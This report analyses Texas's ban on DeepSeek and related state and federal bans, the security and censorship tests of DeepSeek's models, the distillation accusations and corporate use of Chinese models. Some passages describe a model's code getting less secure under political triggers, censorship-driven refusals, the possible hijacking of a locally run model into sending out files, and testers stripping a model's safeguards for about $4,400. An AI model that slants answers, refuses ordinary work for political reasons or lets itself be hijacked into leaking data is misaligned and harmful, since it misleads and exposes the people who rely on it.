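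The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the security of code written by the full R1 model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it reported giving the model 50 programming tasks and adding details about the customer, such as its industry or a link to Tibet, in 121 combinations. It ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. Without any added detail, 19% of R1's code had security flaws. The equivalent rate for a Western open model was 16%, according to Lawfare. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

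CrowdStrike advertised this as an increase of "up to 50%", but the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Another AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would be more likely to hide such a difference than to create it, so the effect is probably real. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Most Texas agencies do not write software for Tibetan customers, so the ordinary 19% is more relevant to them, and it is close to the Western model's rate.

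### Censored answers

DeepSeek's models do slant their answers on Chinese politics, even when someone else runs them. CAISI ran its own copies of the models, asked them 190 questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. *Red Lines* reports that the original R1 reflected 0.9% of the talking points in English and 9.3% in Chinese. For R1-0528, released four months later, the figures were 15.9% and 25.7%. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

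DeepSeek's record does not support the conclusion in *Red Lines* that Chinese models grow more aligned with the party in each generation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1, which came out after R1-0528, scored only 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. In December 2025, CAISI still ranked R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

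Censorship is a good reason for a state university not to rely on DeepSeek for a course on Taiwan. It has little to do with "data-harvesting", the danger Abbott named, and it would not affect most office work. But CrowdStrike found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused.

### One confidential file, three ways to use DeepSeek

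Suppose an employee of a Texas agency wants a summary of a confidential personnel file.

If an agency employee pastes text into the DeepSeek app, it goes to the company's servers in China. DeepSeek may keep the text while her account exists, use it for training and share it with service providers. The Chinese government could demand it. Even if she deleted the chat, her agency could not verify that every copy was gone. All the weaknesses of the app and the model also apply.

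She could instead use a DeepSeek model hosted by an American cloud company such as Microsoft. The file then goes to Microsoft's servers under its contract with the agency, and DeepSeek receives nothing. The agency has to trust Microsoft, as it would with any other cloud product. The model may still write flawed code or give slanted answers, and researchers found that a DeepSeek model on Microsoft's service repeated the party's line on Taiwan. As of June 2026, Microsoft was the only major provider to have claimed that it tested a Chinese model rigorously, according to *Red Lines*. The employee also needs to know where the model runs, because an American company can build an app that passes each prompt to DeepSeek's own service, which would send the file to China.

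If an agency runs a copy of DeepSeek's model on its own server, the files employees give it stay on that server, because a model's parameters are numbers and cannot contact anyone by themselves. If the agency connects the model to email and the internet, however, the model could be hijacked and made to send those files out. Blocking its outside connections removes most of that risk.

*Red Lines* argues that running a model locally "does not contain these risks", because the model's ideology and vulnerability to hijacking remain and because wide use makes Americans dependent on Chinese developers. But the report accepts that a local copy sends no data to China. An agency can test for the remaining problems or avoid them by limiting what the model does.

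Texas's wording clearly covers only the first of these uses. The Office of the Texas Governor described the rule as a ban on "downloading and using these apps", and an employee who uses Microsoft's service neither downloads nor opens DeepSeek's app. The A&M System's broader reading would forbid all three, but some cases would still be hard to classify. DeepSeek has published smaller models made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and an agency could reasonably ask whether those are DeepSeek's products or Meta's. The federal order of October 2026 covers outside products built on DeepSeek, but *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that these are difficult to track.

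### For and against bans by country of origin

Critics of the ban object that American companies collect much the same data. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* compares DeepSeek with OpenAI and concludes that the main difference is where the data ends up. Data brokers also sell Americans' locations and habits in bulk, so foreign governments would still have other sources if one chatbot were banned. Defenders reply that they worry about where the data goes because a Texas court can reach OpenAI but cannot easily reach DeepSeek. A 2024 federal law also forbids brokers to sell sensitive data to China or companies under its control, and brokers do not normally sell the confidential text that employees type into chatbots. The defenders are right about government files, but the ban does very little to protect Texans' privacy in general.

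The ban also does not protect people who use DeepSeek on their own devices. In Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025), privacy experts advised users not to sign up through a Google or Apple account and not to type in anything that identifies them. These precautions leave users to protect themselves. But Texas has far more authority over its own equipment than over a resident's phone, as the ruling against Montana's TikTok ban showed. If courts would block a broader ban, the narrow one may protect more people.

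The more serious objection is that Texas bans software by name instead of setting a security standard. A standard could require every chatbot, American or Chinese, to encrypt its traffic, keep government data in the United States and pass a hijacking test. It would exclude an insecure American product that the list ignores. It could also allow an agency to run GLM-5.2 on its own server, which the list, read broadly, forbids despite that model's good results. The list also gives developers no way to get off it by fixing a fault.

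Defenders of banning products by name have two good answers. First, the Chinese government could demand user data after a product has been tested, so no test result can make a service run from China safe for confidential files. This argument is convincing for the DeepSeek app but hardly applies to a copy of the model on a state server. Second, a ban by name can be enforced quickly. Texas blocked DeepSeek 11 days after the release of R1, whereas CAISI took eight months to publish its security results. A state that waited for those results would have let its employees use the app while Wiz and NowSecure were finding its worst known faults.

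## Other states, Washington and the rivalry with China

Texas banned DeepSeek four days after the company upset American stock markets. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, shares in Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, fell 17%. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 3%. Investors had expected the best AI to need ever more chips, and DeepSeek appeared to have nearly caught up with OpenAI while using relatively few. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

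Much of the shock came from the training cost of $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported for V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure covered the chip time for V3's final training run. It excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1, so it was not comparable with an American company's whole AI budget.

The market reaction changed how officials talked about the app. The risk of leaked personnel files did not depend on how good DeepSeek's model was, but Paxton also accused the company of undermining American AI dominance. Federal officials later accused DeepSeek of copying its abilities from American models, an allegation unrelated to users' data.

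### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer asks one AI model many questions and trains another on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities for much less money than developing them from scratch. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of use forbid.

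OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, but it published no data. A year later, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek.

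The US government then made the same accusation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The most detailed accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to get training data for V3 and R1, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of that data. It also describes the methods of the Chinese companies it accuses, including resellers that hide where requests come from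 and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek includes no logs, account records or matching outputs that an outsider could check, and its dates conflict. It names 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, according to Digital Today (2026). R1 had come out seven months earlier. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they gave.

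DeepSeek has answered only in part. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 accusations.

DeepSeek probably trained some of its models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, since two companies and three agencies independently accuse it of this. But nobody has publicly shown that R1's performance in January 2025 depended on this training. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. A device ban would not stop distillation, because it only restricts Texans' use of DeepSeek.

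### How the bans spread among the states

New York followed Texas in barring DeepSeek from government devices on 10 February 2025, and Virginia did the same a day later. By the end of April, at least seven states had done so. The number may be higher, because a state technology office can block an app without announcing it.

| State | Date in 2025 | Who acted | Form | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
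| Texas | 31 January | Greg Abbott, Republican | Governor's directive | DeepSeek and five other apps |
| New York | 10 February | Kathy Hochul, Democrat | Governor's directive | DeepSeek |
| Virginia | 11 February | Glenn Youngkin, Republican | Executive Order 46 | DeepSeek |
| Tennessee | March | Bill Lee, Republican | Governor's directive | DeepSeek and Manus, another AI service with Chinese origins |
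| Alabama | March | Kay Ivey, Republican | Governor's directive | DeepSeek and Manus |
| Oklahoma | March | Kevin Stitt, Republican | Governor's directive | DeepSeek |
| Kansas | April | Republican legislature; Laura Kelly, Democrat, signed | Statute (House Bill 2313) | AI platforms tied to "countries of concern" |

The content of other governors' bans suggests that they mostly reused their own TikTok rules rather than copying Abbott, even though the bans came in quick succession. More than 30 states had already barred TikTok from government devices, so their lawyers and technicians knew how to write and enforce such a rule. New York and Virginia did not adopt Abbott's wider list, and Tennessee had acted against the three brokerage apps months before he did.

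Virginia also gave fuller reasons than Texas. Youngkin's order cited studies that found unencrypted data and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Abbott's example may have led other governors to act sooner, but they had the same template and the same news about DeepSeek.

### One app, a list or a whole category

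The states designed their bans in three ways, each with a different flaw. New York and Virginia banned only DeepSeek. Staff can easily understand such a rule, and technicians can enforce it at once. Virginia's order covers employees, contractors on state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). But an employee barred from using DeepSeek could switch to Moonshot's Kimi, which raises the same worry about Chinese servers.

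Texas's list of companies addresses that problem only if officials keep it current. They did not add Moonshot and Alibaba until almost a year after the DeepSeek ban.

Kansas barred a category, so its law can apply to a new Chinese chatbot on the day it appears. But someone has to decide which companies belong in the category, which is easy for a state-owned company and harder for a private one with investors in several countries, or for a start-up that has moved from China to Singapore, as Manus did.

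All three designs have trouble with a Chinese model inside an American product. Anysphere, a San Francisco company, makes the popular coding tool Cursor. It built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A programmer at a Texas agency who uses Cursor never opens an app from a listed company, yet Moonshot's work helps write the agency's code. It is unclear from the Texas list whether that breaks the rule.

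### Washington's bans

Some federal bodies restricted DeepSeek within their own organizations before any state did. The Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use it. The Pentagon began blocking the website a few days later, after some of its employees had used it, and NASA barred DeepSeek on 31 January, the same day as Texas.

In February 2025, members of both chambers of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek across the executive branch. The House bill was called the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek, or any successor from High-Flyer, from agencies' technology, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Congress had used almost the same wording against TikTok and ByteDance in 2022. Neither DeepSeek bill appears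 to have become law. In December 2025, Congress passed a narrower measure, section 6604 of the defense authorization act for 2026, which targets DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The Department of Homeland Security filled most of the remaining gap using an existing statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, a council of federal agencies examines suppliers that may threaten national security and can recommend an exclusion and removal order. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first such order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

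Nagle (2026) points out in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that Homeland Security did not publish its DeepSeek order, number 2026-01, until 20 October, although the order is dated 24 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those companies' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems and systems for the most sensitive intelligence.

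The department's reasons resemble those Texas officials gave in 2025, but it worded them more carefully. It called DeepSeek "privately-owned", whereas Abbott had described the banned products as Chinese government-based. It warned that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC", but did not claim that the Chinese government had obtained any. It also said the models "may contain malware". In its footnotes, it cited public sources including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee's report and NowSecure's test of the iPhone app. That test was 17 months old by July 2026. The department also relied on evidence from the council, so it may have had better information that it did not publish.

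Agencies had 60 days to request an exception in writing. They had to show a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant the exception. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public saw the order.

The federal order is narrower than the Texas list in the companies it names and broader in what it does about them:

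- **Companies.** The order covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so a federal civilian employee could use Kimi or another Chinese model that a Texas state employee may not.
- **Products built on DeepSeek.** Homeland Security covered them explicitly, while Texas has left agencies to guess.
- **Exceptions.** CISA decides for every federal civilian agency, which should produce more consistent results than the Texas system, where each agency head decides.
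- **Contractors.** A company may not supply or use a barred product while performing a federal contract that the order covers, and must check a government database for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Texas's rule restricts contractors mainly when they handle state business on their devices.
- **The supplier's rights.** The 2018 act lets a supplier respond to the council's recommendation and challenge an order in a federal appeals court. Texas offers a listed company no comparable procedure.

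The federal order does not stop private businesses and individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also does not bind Texas agencies, except where they work as federal contractors.

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade, and would protect Chinese companies' rights. When other countries restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, the ministry had said that China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. That assurance does not address the main American concern, that Chinese law itself permits such demands.

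### American companies keep using Chinese models

Private companies have moved in the opposite direction from governments. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which they announced in Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They studied three companies:

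- Airbnb, the rental platform, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
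- Anysphere used Moonshot's model as the base for Cursor's Composer 2.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough to compete with American ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Customization matters because a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own support cases and keep the resulting model.

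Abbott's main worry hardly applies to this kind of use. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen object to the models themselves and to America's growing reliance on them. In the foreword to their report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee compare Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees argue that AI could be harder to remove, because developers can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

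DoorDash's answers weaken that comparison. The company estimated that it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model inside a larger system, but that most other uses could be moved almost immediately. Six months is a serious disruption, but carriers needed years to replace equipment on cell towers. The chairmen have a stronger argument about hidden use, as the Cursor case shows.

They also warn that the low prices may not last. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running a model it had already downloaded, within the terms of its license, but would need another supplier for the next one. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how wide adoption helps Chinese developers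 improve their models, which then attract more users.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, in work on federal contracts and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for federal use. They also recommended an American program for open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. That list would also help Texas agencies apply the state's ban, since they need to know which models their products contain.

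### How close Chinese models are to American ones

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American model in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a public proprietary model had first reached it. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, so it never matched the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

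Other measurements give longer gaps. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's former flagship, Opus 4.8, in a popular comparison of chatbots' text answers. The headline was an exaggeration, because Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind at its release. American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

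The gap matters most in hacking. The chairmen argued that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind", because Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had judged too dangerous for general release. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3. What people can do with a downloaded copy matters more than the exact lag. According to Bot Mutiny, testers spent about $4,400 to reduce how often Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. People can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models in the same way.

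### What a state ban can change

A state ban has little effect on this competition. DeepSeek loses some users of its free chatbot, and Chinese AI services lose a few possible customers. The ban does not apply to the private companies that have adopted Chinese models or the Chinese engineers who build them. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public library of open models in the year before the House report. That figure covers users worldwide, not just Americans, but it shows how small a part of the market state employees are.

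A ban on employees' use of these models also cannot protect a state from attackers who use them. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that describe a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers since February 2025.

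A state has more influence as a buyer. Texas could require software vendors to disclose which models their products contain, and a company that sells the same product to Texas and to private customers might then change it for both. The state also gives up less by avoiding Chinese models than it used to. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agency summarizing documents on its own server would rarely notice the difference.
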